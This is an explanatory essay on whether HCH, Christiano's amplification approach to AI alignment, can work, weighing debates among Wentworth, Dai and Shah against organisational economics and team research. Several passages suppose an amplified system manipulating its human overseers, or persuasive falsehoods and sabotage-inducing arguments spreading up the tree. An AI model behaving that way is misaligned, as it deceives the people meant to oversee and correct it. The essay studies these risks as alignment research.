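Yudkowsky doubted that a system of workers with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent the wheel. If the system did become much cleverer than its workers, perhaps by searching for whatever they approved of, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned workers could carry out a search like that and that it would put everyone "back to square one". Amplification therefore has to make the system more capable without such a search. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far people can split up thinking, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple, concrete tasks on which they expected different results and testing them.

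Ought went on to run tests with people, including the relays. Wentworth had heard about the plan from Christiano in summer 2019 and was already sure it would fail, so he asked what the fallback was. As he remembers it, Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research.

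## The view that institutions are a poor guide in either direction

In replies to Wentworth's post, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah both argued that HCH differs too much from a real organisation to be judged by what offices are like. Dai is a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, and Shah is an alignment researcher. Dai pointed out that copies of one person share goals and that adding more of them costs almost nothing. Shah agreed and added that every copy can use a way of working that somebody designed once, that the tree can grow far larger than any organisation, and that no outside body imposes rules on it.

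The differences between human institutions and HCH made Shah more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth was. But Dai described himself as "pretty skeptical about HCH" overall, and complained only that Wentworth was too confident or hadn't explained himself. In an earlier comment, Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's only because it was less mature and fewer people had criticised it.

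Wentworth thought conclusions about human institutions generally carry over to HCH because its workers are imitations of people. Imitating people is supposed to produce workers with trustworthy aims, but he expects it to reproduce human failings too. Shah instead had in mind an AI system with roughly human ability that is just trying to do the task and has none of a person's other desires. He admitted that producing such a system might be the hard part.

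Each side also thought the other needed to provide an argument. Wentworth wanted a reason to believe that the differences between HCH and real organisations remove the main causes of organisational failure, and Dai wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

### Labour that costs almost nothing

Dai asked whether coordination would still be scarce if a tree could add coordinators at will, and Wentworth replied that each extra one would help less than the last.

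Free labour could also make possible the heavy checking that defenders of HCH have in mind. One commenter would add work on designing how the workers cooperate and teaching them to reason better. If all this took 99 per cent of the effort, a firm would need a hundred times as many staff, but a tree whose workers each ask 20 subquestions would need only two more levels, which multiply its size by about 400. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all this extra work itself, and that each part looked about as hard as aligning AI. He agreed that copying people could change a great deal, but thought HCH "a really terrible way to organize those copies".

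*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) supports Dai on one point, noting that firms can become less efficient as they grow because they can't replicate good managers and unusual talents. HCH could replicate them, but the copies would still have to communicate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) points out that AI agents that work together currently have to put their reasoning into words or at least read shared text, which sets a minimum overhead and delay. In HCH, the equivalent overhead is reading time, which extra workers don't reduce.

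### One protocol for every copy

To illustrate Shah's point about protocols, suppose a manual on how to split up problems takes 40 hours to learn. A firm with 10,000 employees would need 400,000 hours of their time to teach it to everyone. In HCH, one person could learn it in 40 hours before being copied, and every worker in the tree would then know it. For the same total training time, HCH could therefore use a much more sophisticated protocol than a firm.

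Wentworth accepted this. He added that if the protocol is what would make HCH work better than existing institutions, it ought to be central to the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with some work of this kind and knew of nobody else doing it. In the same reply, though, he said he was still moderately sceptical when he pictured a real bureaucracy with this advantage.

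A proposal from before this exchange describes one possible protocol of this kind, in which a research team writes a manual on how to split questions safely, tests it on many people, and hires workers to follow it. In the extreme version, the team writes down 100 million possible questions, with subquestions for each and a short program to combine the answers, so the "human" in HCH is just a lookup table. One reader objected that the researchers would then have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance, which Christiano's approach had promised to avoid. Workers with a manual can at least cope with typing mistakes and other things the manual doesn't cover. But the more the protocol does, the more HCH's success depends on a few people who had plenty of time to think, rather than on the workers.

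Shah expected a group of copies of himself to do far better than he could alone, if they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it to their needs. HCH's workers can start out knowing the protocol, but they can't adapt it as they go because each one forgets everything after a single question. Someone outside the tree would have to revise it between runs.

### A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers

If each worker can ask two subquestions, then after 100 rounds of amplification and distillation the model would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, roughly ten billion billion times the number of humans who have ever lived. Shah granted that the approximation would probably be fairly bad, but thought that a tree this size could use strategies that no human bureaucracy can.

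Wentworth rejected this. As far as he could see, bureaucracies' problems get worse as they grow. Perhaps something changes at enormous sizes, he said, but you could say that about anything, and he saw no reason to expect a change for the better.

Shah then conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if a small tree does at least slightly better than one worker, a medium tree does better than a small one, and so on. As a crude illustration, if capability is treated as a single number, a 10 per cent gain per round multiplies it by nearly 14,000 over 100 rounds, while a 1 per cent loss per round reduces it to 37 per cent of its starting value.

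Shah expected each step to improve results, partly because of the shared goals and common protocol, and partly because small teams in real life do better than individuals. So he too used real organisations as a guide, at least to small groups. Wentworth agreed about small groups, and thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he does alone.

Wentworth said the copies would do well mainly because they wouldn't use many of themselves. He thought they would politely refuse to take part in HCH. Left to organise themselves, they would work in small in-person teams, discuss things on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. He also distrusted this kind of exercise, because most people probably think a bureaucracy of their own copies would work better than existing bureaucracies. He thought most of them are wrong, since fairly average people already staff the existing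 ones.

Shah's argument would survive diminishing returns. If a group's output grew only with the square root of its size, as one of Wentworth's readers guessed, 2¹⁰⁰ workers would still do the work of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Wentworth's argument requires that adding workers stop increasing output altogether or reduce it. One commenter said that this is plainly false of employees in real companies.

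Copies may reach such a limit sooner than employees do, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure how many members of a team of language models contribute independent evidence. In some teams, extra members keep adding evidence, while in others they soon add almost nothing. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two workers have correlation *r*, then *N* workers provide as much evidence as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand workers provide as much evidence as just under five independent ones, and 2¹⁰⁰ workers provide as much as five.

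This limit applies when many copies answer or check the same question, but not when they work on different parts of a problem. Proponents can also lower the correlation by copying a team of people who think differently, as one of them suggested to Wentworth.

### Rules from outside

Shah's other difference is that governments and the public watch large organisations and force rules on them, while small teams and start-ups can often ignore those rules. He presumed that this wouldn't happen to an alignment scheme. Wentworth wondered whether safety measures would have a similar effect, for example if researchers required an AI system to keep each step of its work transparent so that people could give feedback.

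Shah thought this was possible. He mostly didn't expect the feedback to be as bad as ordinary regulation, because outsiders who impose bad rules on a bureaucracy aren't very attentive, whereas the people training an AI system would be. He was unsure whether the demand for transparency was itself a bad rule that would cause terrible bureaucratic problems.

HCH's basic design supports Wentworth's case better than his own example does. For the sake of training and safety, outsiders limit workers to 15-minute sessions, ban them from talking to other workers and restrict how much they may read. Regulators don't stop a company's engineers from remembering their earlier work. HCH's workers also lack the courts, customers and inspectors that sometimes catch mistakes an organisation has overlooked.

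### Programs, immune systems and ants

Another commenter complained that Wentworth compared HCH almost entirely with humans and their institutions. He thought that someone who started from computer programs or insects would often see why lessons from institutions might not carry over to advanced AI. A program's parts don't compete for promotion, and copying them takes no effort.

A different reader proposed the immune system as a comparison. Its cells are blind and unintelligent, and none has information about how many bacteria are in the body, yet together they defend it. The reader credited this to the body's ability to make billions of cells a day with the same "source code", which removes most problems of coordination and trust. The code isn't exactly the same in every cell, since some immune cells rearrange part of their DNA to recognise different threats.

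Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that people who build teams of AI agents often copy human organisations, for example by giving the agents roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. The paper instead uses the theory of distributed computing, which deals with many machines working on one job. Amdahl's law, a result from that field, gives the greatest possible speed-up from *s* workers as 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel. However many workers there are, they can finish a job at most 20 times as fast as one worker if 95 per cent of it can run in parallel, and at most twice as fast if only half can.

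They tested the law on teams of one to five agents, giving each team 20 programming subtasks. When 18 of the subtasks were independent, teams averaged about 2.2 times the speed of one agent. When 16 depended on one another, extra agents made almost no difference. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, so the agents didn't have to divide the work themselves.

The comparison with programs only partly favours HCH, because extra workers, even free ones, can't speed up steps that must happen in order. But this limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies only to speed, so a slow HCH tree might still reach the answer.

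*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* reports an experiment in which ants and people had to move a large load through a confined space. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. humans* (2025), the load was T-shaped and had to pass through narrow slits. Ants did better in larger groups and humans did worse. So whether you expect 2¹⁰⁰ workers to help may depend on whether you picture them as ants or as people.

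One weakness of programs, immune systems and ant colonies as models for HCH is that their parts didn't work out how to divide the task. Programmers divided it for the programs, and evolution divided it for the cells and the ants. HCH's workers have to split each new question themselves, which makes them more like people in an office.

### Why the differences weaken both arguments

The differences that Dai and Shah list all look like advantages for HCH. If they were only advantages, they would weaken only the case against HCH. A proponent could say that firms design cars despite office politics, expensive staff and regulators, so a tree without these handicaps should do at least as well.

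But organisations may also depend on some things that HCH gives up. Employees with different backgrounds catch different mistakes, and a firm that has to pay for labour has a reason to stop failing projects. Nobody knows how well a car company would do if its staff also had to work without memory or colleagues, as workers in weak HCH do.

Doubts about comparing HCH with firms weaken the evidence from good and bad records equally. Suppose you think HCH has an even chance of working. Suppose also that, if HCH and firms succeed or fail for the same reasons, a bad record among firms would lower that chance to 10 per cent and a good record would raise it to 90. If you think there is only one chance in four that the reasons are the same, and that otherwise the record is no evidence either way, a bad record lowers the chance only to 40 per cent and a good one raises it only to 60. Someone who dismisses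 dysfunctional offices because HCH is so different therefore can't cite the electric car as evidence for HCH, unless they can explain why the causes of success carry over and the causes of failure don't.

This objection doesn't defeat the argument from imitation, which doesn't require HCH to resemble a firm. But a tree that faithfully simulated a firm would also reproduce its failures.

One reader thought people could play an "endless and uninteresting game" of finding real examples for and against splitting up problems. Wentworth replied that the existing world offers far more evidence than any other source and takes far fewer resources to study, so anyone who sets it aside will make progress orders of magnitude more slowly. He added that aligning AI by splitting up problems requires most real thinking problems to be splittable, so an endless supply of counterexamples would be enough to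 rule it out. That doesn't quite follow, since a small minority of problems could supply endless counterexamples.

Wentworth is right that evidence from organisations is easy to get, but it helps only where a cause of failure in organisations would also operate in HCH. He and Dai disagreed most about whether organisations fail because their members want different things.

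## Whether coordination gets easy when everyone wants the same thing

Dai based his view on the theory of the firm, which asks why firms exist when people could simply contract with one another. He pointed out that its standard models all assume people have different interests. A monopolist, for example, charges more than its product costs to make, so some customers who would have paid the cost go without. If the seller and customers wanted the same thing, the seller would charge the cost and those customers could buy. Dai thought most of the other inefficiencies in these models would also disappear if people shared interests, which would make it puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist. He expected copies of one person to avoid much of the waste found in organisations because they would share a goal.

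Wentworth, who had read some of the same literature, thinks the main difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out whose actions led to a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, because you can't reward good work if you can't tell who did it. Wentworth thinks the information matters at least as much as the reward, and that prices would be useful even to people who share a goal because prices carry information.

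HCH would need to assign credit too. Suppose the tree of 8,421 sessions gives a wrong answer although every worker was honest. If one worker on the bottom row made a mistake, it is fairly easy to trace. Somebody checks the 20 answers that the top worker received, then the 20 behind the bad one, then the 20 behind that. But if the fault lies in how somebody split the problem, and every worker correctly answered the question they saw, no single answer looks wrong. The full record is about 842,000 words, which would take about 56 hours to read, and each worker has 15 minutes.

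Dai objected that real institutions can't show how much this matters. Everyone in them has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve, so when credit goes to the wrong person, an observer can't tell whether honest people would have done better. Wentworth replied that some groups are nearly honest. Most of the start-ups he had worked at had about 20 people who seemed to want the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He admitted that an organisation can hardly grow very big without letting in some "credit monsters". Another commenter described a shared house in the pandemic whose members trusted one another completely about their exposure to the virus, but still often spent hours a week negotiating what each could do.

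These are a few people's recollections, and even friendly colleagues have careers of their own. Wentworth replied that people also claim credit and hide awkward evidence by reflex, and that imitations of people would do the same.

### Messages that persuade

Wentworth's other argument doesn't assume that anyone has bad intentions. He imagines a worker far down the tree who ignores the question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is persuasive, each worker above may pass it up, whether or not it is true. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and workers who received several would have to choose between them, so any message that reached the top would have been selected repeatedly for persuasiveness. A milder version of this could happen to ordinary answers, since an answer that leaves out the evidence against it is often more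 convincing.

The risk that a persuasive falsehood reaches the final answer depends heavily on the depth of the tree. Suppose each worker asks 20 subquestions, one bottom-row worker in 1,000 writes a persuasive falsehood, and every worker above lets through one in ten of those they receive. With three levels below the top, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any falsehood gets into the final answer. With ten levels, the expected number that do is about one. Each extra level multiplies the number of falsehoods by 20 but cuts their chance of survival only tenfold, so the expected number doubles. It would shrink with each level only if workers caught more than 95 per cent of the falsehoods they received, so a defender of HCH needs workers who can do that in a single session. Falsehoods that have already fooled several workers will also be harder to catch than average.

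One commenter thought HCH was especially vulnerable because its workers rarely get to test anything, and asked about a version made of scientists who could run experiments on many of the subquestions. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about that version. He also thought copies of himself would watch for such messages, though he wasn't confident this would be enough and was much more pessimistic about most other people. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could turn out to be a major problem, but he didn't know of good real-world evidence that it is enough by itself to make teams not worth having.

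Such evidence would be hard to find, since a misleading report in a real office may have spread either because it was persuasive or because it suited somebody. Dai asked Wentworth why he talked about offices rather than a theory or mathematical model, if one showed that credit assignment would be a big problem for HCH.

### Teams with one goal and different information

Since the 1950s, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop team theory, economists have built models in which everyone shares a goal. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys this work and what grew out of it. In the basic model, the world is in some state *x*, and each team member *i* sees only a signal *yᵢ* about it and chooses an action *aᵢ* based on that signal. The payoff ω(*x*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*) is the same for everybody, and the team looks for the rules for turning signals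 into actions that maximize the expected payoff.

Shared goals help in two ways, as Dai would expect. Giving a member more accurate information can never make the team worse off, because the member could always act as before. The best plan for the team is also the best plan for each member, given what the others are doing, so nobody has a reason to depart from it. Neither is generally true when interests conflict. But the members still know different things, and that alone can make the team do much worse.

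Coordination can be hard even when everyone wants the same thing, as shown by a 2006 model by Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos, which Garicano and Prat set out. Suppose a project has 21 parts, each with its own worker. One worker discovers that their part should depart from the usual design, and the other 20 parts have to fit it. The worker tells the others, but each message gets through only with probability *p*, and a colleague who hears nothing assumes the usual design. If suiting the local facts and fitting the other parts matter equally, the team does best if the worker makes only a fraction 1 / (1 + 20(1 − *p*)) of the change that the facts call for. That fraction is a third when 90 per cent of messages get through, and 83 per cent when 99 per cent do.

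Dessein and Santos find that organisations facing a lot of local uncertainty should give people broader jobs and have them communicate more. HCH could add communication, for example by having several workers restate each message, although somebody would have to spend part of a session reading the restatements. It couldn't give workers broader jobs, because sessions last only 15 minutes.

The survey also includes a result by Prat on which teams work best. People who see the world alike make the best team when their actions have to match, but a team searching for something does better with people who see it differently, because their mistakes don't coincide. Copies of one person would therefore be well suited to fitting parts together but badly suited to looking for a new proof.

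Team theory also assumes that every member knows what the payoff is. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, models managers who choose a project for a boss who wants a particular kind. A manager can look for the wrong kind because of private aims or because of a misunderstanding about what the analysis is for, and the model treats both cases the same way because the effect is the same. A worker in weak HCH who can't tell what the answer is for could want exactly what the person at the top wants and still choose as badly as a selfish worker.

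### Adding 1,000 numbers

Team theory does not model how long communication takes. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors of limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many managers it needed and how long it took to turn information into a decision. The usual illustration is adding a list of numbers. In one step, a manager can read a number from the list or a colleague's total and add it to a running total. The managers make no mistakes and aim only to get the sum.

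One manager needs 1,000 steps to add 1,000 numbers. Ten managers can add 100 numbers each in 100 steps, leaving ten totals. In the next step, five managers each add a colleague's total to their own, leaving five. Three more steps reduce these to three, then two, then one, so the whole job takes 104 steps. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives the time for Radner's fastest arrangement as *N*/*P* + log₂ *P*, for *N* items and *P* managers, where *P* is a power of two that divides *N*. Rounding the logarithm up to a whole number gives the times below.

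| Managers | Steps spent adding | Steps spent combining | Total steps | Readings by all managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 1,009 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 1,099 |
| 500 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1,499 |

The last 400 managers save only six steps, and adding more saves none. With 1,000 managers, each reads one number and then they combine their totals in ten rounds, which again takes 11 steps. A manager can take in only one other total at a time, so each step can at best halve the number of totals, and getting from 1,000 to one takes ten halvings. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) states the general rule that the time grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items, however many managers are available.

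This is mostly good news for HCH. A million numbers would take 21 steps and a billion would take 31, so a tree with enough workers can handle an enormous amount of material. Waiting doesn't use up a worker's session. Delay does more harm when the question is about something that keeps changing. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, models a central office allocating resources among shops whose costs keep changing. With two or three tiers, the cost per shop eventually rises with size, even if managers are unpaid, because the centre acts on old information.

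Van Zandt and Radner go further, with an example in which a single manager is best even though extra managers are free. Reading a subordinate's report uses up time that the manager could spend on fresh information. They compare the choice to one between reading today's newspaper and listening to someone's summary of the past five days' news. The worker at the top of an HCH tree has the same problem, even when the question never goes out of date, because every answer they read takes time away from thinking about the question itself.

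Adding is also an unusually easy task to share. It is associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* equals *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the numbers doesn't matter either. A manager who receives the total of 100 numbers therefore never needs to see the numbers. Radner's fastest arrangement depends on associativity, and finding the largest number is associative too.

The median, or middle number, of a list can't always be found from the medians of its parts. Suppose three workers receive 1, 2, 9; 3, 4, 5; and 6, 7, 8. They correctly report medians of 2, 4 and 7, and the worker above them correctly picks the median of those, which is 4. The median of all nine numbers is 5. The workers did what their superior asked but left out numbers the superior needed. They could have sent up all their numbers, but then the superior would have had to read everything. The results of thinking are often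 more like medians than like totals, which can simply be added together. A summary of a failed proof, for example, may omit the one step that would have helped somebody on another branch.

For tasks that do combine well, a tree can be more accurate than one person as well as faster. Schulte and Grüner add mistakes to Radner's model. Their managers share the same preferences and look for the best of *N* projects by comparing two at a time, but they sometimes reject the better one. Suppose there are 1,024 projects and a manager gets each comparison right nine times in ten. A single manager who works through the whole list picks the best project less than 1 per cent of the time, because it typically has to survive hundreds of comparisons. Under Schulte and Grüner's formula, 512 managers find it 35 per cent of the time, because it has to survive only ten. That figure assumes the managers' mistakes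 are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one person. Even then, an organisation whose managers all want the same thing picks the wrong project about two times in three.

### Passing hard problems upward

Luis Garicano's 2000 model, which Garicano and Prat also cover, explains hierarchies as a way to save on learning. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists who can solve rarer ones. Suppose workers can solve 80 per cent of their problems, and a specialist spends a tenth as long hearing about each of the others as a worker spends on a problem. One specialist can then serve 50 workers, none of whom has to learn the rare cases. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reviewing later work on hierarchies of this kind, report that the evidence is still at an early stage but has so far confirmed many of the main implications.

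Nobody in this model is selfish. The hierarchy exists because learning is expensive and explaining takes time. In Radner's model, it exists because one person would take too long to do the work alone. So large hierarchical firms in a world of shared goals would be less puzzling than Dai suggested.

In HCH, by contrast, a worker who can't solve a problem splits it and passes the pieces down to copies who know no more than the worker does. Copying reduces the training needed, but nobody in the tree can start out knowing more than one person can learn. A worker who gets stuck can only say so in the answer, and the worker above has no more expertise. In strong HCH, the stuck worker could at least search the shared memory for something an earlier worker had found.

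These models partly meet Dai's request for a theory that doesn't rest on what offices are like. Sharing a goal removes the losses that come from conflict, but delay and lost information remain. Delay should worry proponents of HCH less, since it grows so slowly and their labour is free. Lost information is harder to deal with, because the person reading the summaries has 15 minutes however many workers are below. The models address Wentworth's own two arguments less well. Nobody in them has to work out afterwards who was at fault, and the mistakes that Schulte and Grüner study are random, whereas Wentworth fears mistakes that spread because people find them convincing.

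## Whether workers need to remember and learn

The argument from imitation depends on step 1, the claim that notes can replace memory. Whether they can depends partly on arithmetic.

### What fits into a 15-minute handover

People read easy prose at about 250 words a minute, so a worker who only read would get through 3,750 words in a 15-minute session. If the notes are 1,500 words long, reading them takes six minutes and leaves nine to think and write.

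| Length of the notes | Minutes spent reading | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 2 | 13 |
| 1,500 words | 6 | 9 |
| 3,000 words | 12 | 3 |
| 3,750 words | 15 | 0 |

With nine minutes of thinking in each 15-minute session, the tree would need about 13,700 sessions instead of 8,192 to get the 2,048 hours of thinking in a working year. The extra sessions hardly matter when labour is almost free.

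The bigger difficulty is how little 1,500 words can hold. If each of the 8,192 workers adds 100 words, together they write about 820,000, and to keep the notes at 1,500, each worker has to delete as much as they add. At the end of the year the notes contain less than 0.2 per cent of what the workers wrote. A person who had spent the year on the problem would also have forgotten most of the details, but could often recall one when something reminded them of it. The workers have to guess in advance which details will matter, and they can't recover the ones they delete.

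The assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute favors HCH, since nobody reads a proof that fast. At 50 words a minute, a worker gets through only 750 words in a 15-minute session. But the short session makes HCH look worse, because Christiano has sometimes imagined workers who get a whole day. A worker with eight hours could spend an hour reading 15,000 words of notes and have seven hours left, so the argument is much easier to defend for workers with a day than for workers with 15 minutes.

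With pointers, nobody has to delete anything, because the notes can lead to all 820,000 words. In strong HCH, shared memory also covers what people on other branches wrote. But a worker still has to know what to look for, can still read only 3,750 words, and can hold no more text in mind at once than before.

Having many workers can partly make up for this. If the year's record is cut into 546 pieces of 1,500 words, there are 148,785 possible pairs. A worker can read both pieces of a pair in 12 minutes and spend three deciding whether they are related. Checking every pair would take about 18 working years, which a large tree can easily supply. But three pieces take 18 minutes to read, which is longer than a worker has. An idea that depends on three passages therefore has to go through summaries, written by workers who didn't know what the idea would be.

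### A problem from the middle of a textbook

Looking things up doesn't deal with Ought's hard case, the problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Suppose the problem contains a term whose definition uses three earlier terms, each of which uses three more, and so on for five layers. Spelling everything out takes 364 definitions. At 40 words each, that is nearly an hour's reading, and a worker would have to delegate most of it. A student who has worked through the earlier chapters thinks of the top term as one idea.

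As a start on replacing the student's experience, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, suggested that workers turn the relevant parts of the textbook into nested structures of pointers that represent the meaning of each statement. Later workers could then ask whether one statement implies another. He noted the resemblance to "good old-fashioned AI", earlier attempts to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. He thought Ought's main advantage over those researchers was that it could accept exponentially large computations. That advantage helps much less if the earlier attempts failed because people couldn't work out the rules than if they failed for lack of computing power. Stuhlmüller also thought that correctly breaking down the understanding of a sentence was much harder than understanding it.

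Mathematics is easier for HCH than most subjects in one respect, because a worker can use a theorem without knowing how anyone proved it. A short note can therefore sometimes pass on the result of months of work. A conclusion about what customers want is harder to use without knowing how someone reached it.

### Translating a sentence in pieces

Dai's main example in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) is translation. People can state little of what they know about translating, and they can use that knowledge only when they see the whole sentence and its context. He argues that splitting the sentence cuts the system off from it. A worker who receives only "the bank", for example, can't tell that the next words are "of the river". Dai thinks people also rely on knowledge they can't state when they work out what a request means, or divide up a task while keeping the user in control.

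Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. In *Universality and security amplification*, he accepts that "we will lose certain abilities" and that the result is an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. The system could recover some of those abilities by learning from outside sources, including human experts, and keeping what it learned.

Dai objected that until the system has learned a lot from outside sources, its workers contribute little beyond carrying out literal instructions, so it isn't clear why anyone should use them instead of ordinary machine learning. He also objected that asking experts raises the original problem again, because long exchanges might corrupt the experts and short ones would lose the knowledge they can apply only to whole sentences. Finally, he warned that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't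 notice when a sentence is ambiguous, so the workers would misread requests without knowing it.

Christiano limits what workers read in order to keep out manipulative text. He points out that extra copies would not help, because an argument that persuaded one copy of him to sabotage the project would persuade ten.

William Saunders thought many readers of Christiano's approach had missed how much this limit changes. His *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two versions of the worker, whom he calls the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer takes requests in ordinary language, has 15 minutes to a day, and can read as much as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders converts this range to about 10 to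 38 words of ordinary English.

If each low-bandwidth worker could read only 10 words, it would take 150 of them to read the 1,500 words of notes, and no worker would see what the others had read. Saunders concludes that in this version the AI doesn't really learn to reason from humans. People first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that. He also warns against finding the high-bandwidth version plausible and then counting Christiano's optimism in its favour, because Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was more likely to work.

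People can make the same mistake about institutions. Firms and laboratories employ people who read whole documents and use their judgement, so these institutions' success is at most evidence about high-bandwidth workers.

Christiano offered some evidence for the low-bandwidth version. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what is in a picture. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and must then support this with simpler claims about lines and angles. If they disagree about a single pixel, the judge can look at it. Christiano thought that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could classify images by working back up from the pixels. But the game is much easier than the tree's task, because a debater who recognises the cat at a glance already knows which details to mention.

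A commenter on Dai's post suspected that workers who see more could be competent but corruptible, while workers who see very little could be trustworthy but not competent. The commenter didn't know whether workers at any point in between would be both competent and trustworthy enough.

### What aircraft factories forget

Real organisations regularly lose people and carry on, which might suggest that files and manuals preserve most of what matters. Economists have tried to measure how much knowledge firms lose.

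In 2000 Lanier Benkard published a study of the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Manufacturers usually need less labour for each successive plane, because their workers and managers learn. Lockheed's labour per plane fell at first, but rose again after the company cut production sharply in the second half of the 1970s. Benkard explained this with a model in which experience fades, and estimated that Lockheed lost roughly 40 per cent of its accumulated experience each year. An old industry rule of thumb is that labour per plane falls by a fifth whenever cumulative experience doubles. By that rule, a firm that built nothing for a year and lost 40 per cent of its experience would need about 18 per cent more labour for the next plane.

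Other economists think Benkard overestimated forgetting. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports on work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. The three looked at costs around strikes, when assembly workers stopped building planes. Costs for both the MD-80 and the L-1011 rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. They also built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of planes already in service, which can lead airlines to demand parts from unfinished planes. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without assuming any organisational forgetting. For the L-1011 they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute, but again found a much smaller role for forgetting than earlier researchers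 had.

This is weaker support for HCH than it first seems, because managers and supervisors stayed at work during the strikes and filled in on the production line. Kleiner and his colleagues give this as a reason why the firms forgot so little. In weak HCH, the whole staff leaves every 15 minutes and only the paperwork stays, and neither side of the dispute studied a factory like that. Building planes also depends on manual skill, so I put little weight on either result as evidence about a tree of workers who only think.

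### Longer training and larger teams

Science is a closer comparison, because researchers leave each other written results. Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, assumes that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. This would not be true if notes could fully replace learning. People can respond to the extra learning by training for longer or specialising more narrowly, and specialists then have to work in teams.

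Jones tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, looking up the ages of many of the inventors. Age at first invention rose by 0.6 or 0.7 years per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose by about 17 per cent per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. In fields where inventors had more to learn, they specialised more and worked in larger teams, but they were not much older at their first patent.

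These findings give both sides some support. People cope with large fields mostly by dividing them up, as proponents of HCH would hope. But they have also had to study for longer over time, even though they could always consult libraries and colleagues. The trends don't prove that more knowledge caused the longer training, since universities and employers changed in other ways too.

In HCH, nobody can train for longer once the tree is running, and copies of one person all have the same speciality. That leaves teamwork, and some researchers have argued that large teams are bad at coming up with new directions. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured disruption with an index that is high when later papers cite a paper without citing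 the work it was based on, and low when they cite both. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reported that as teams grow from one person to 50, disruption falls by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. About two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same scientists on teams of different sizes and controlled for the papers' topics.

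There is now serious doubt that this effect is real. The index is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*), where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *B* the number that cite both the paper and something on its reference list, and *R* the number that cite only something on the list. If *F* is 30, *B* is 10 and *R* is 60, the index is 0.2. If the same paper had a longer reference list, five of the 30 might also cite something on it, which would move them from *F* to *B*, and *R* might rise to 160. The index would then be 0.05, although the paper's contribution is the same. Papers by larger teams tend to have longer reference lists, so they could score lower for this reason alone.

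Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, allowed for this and other changes in how scientists cite. They found that disruption rises very slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25, which they regard as noise. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), two of whom belong to a group that defends the original result, replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the reversal came from counting citations for only five years. They reproduced the positive effect with a five-year window but found a negative one when they counted for ten years or more. They think small teams' papers take longer to get noticed.

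Huang and Xie (2026) also challenged this defence in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They analysed 47 million papers, randomly deleting references from papers by larger teams until their lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, 30 years or without limit. They also designed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. Its mean is 0.19 for solo authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. On six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning ones, the new index ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 79 per cent for the old index. Huang and Xie caution that larger teams may differ in their topics or resources, so team size itself might not be what makes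 their papers more disruptive.

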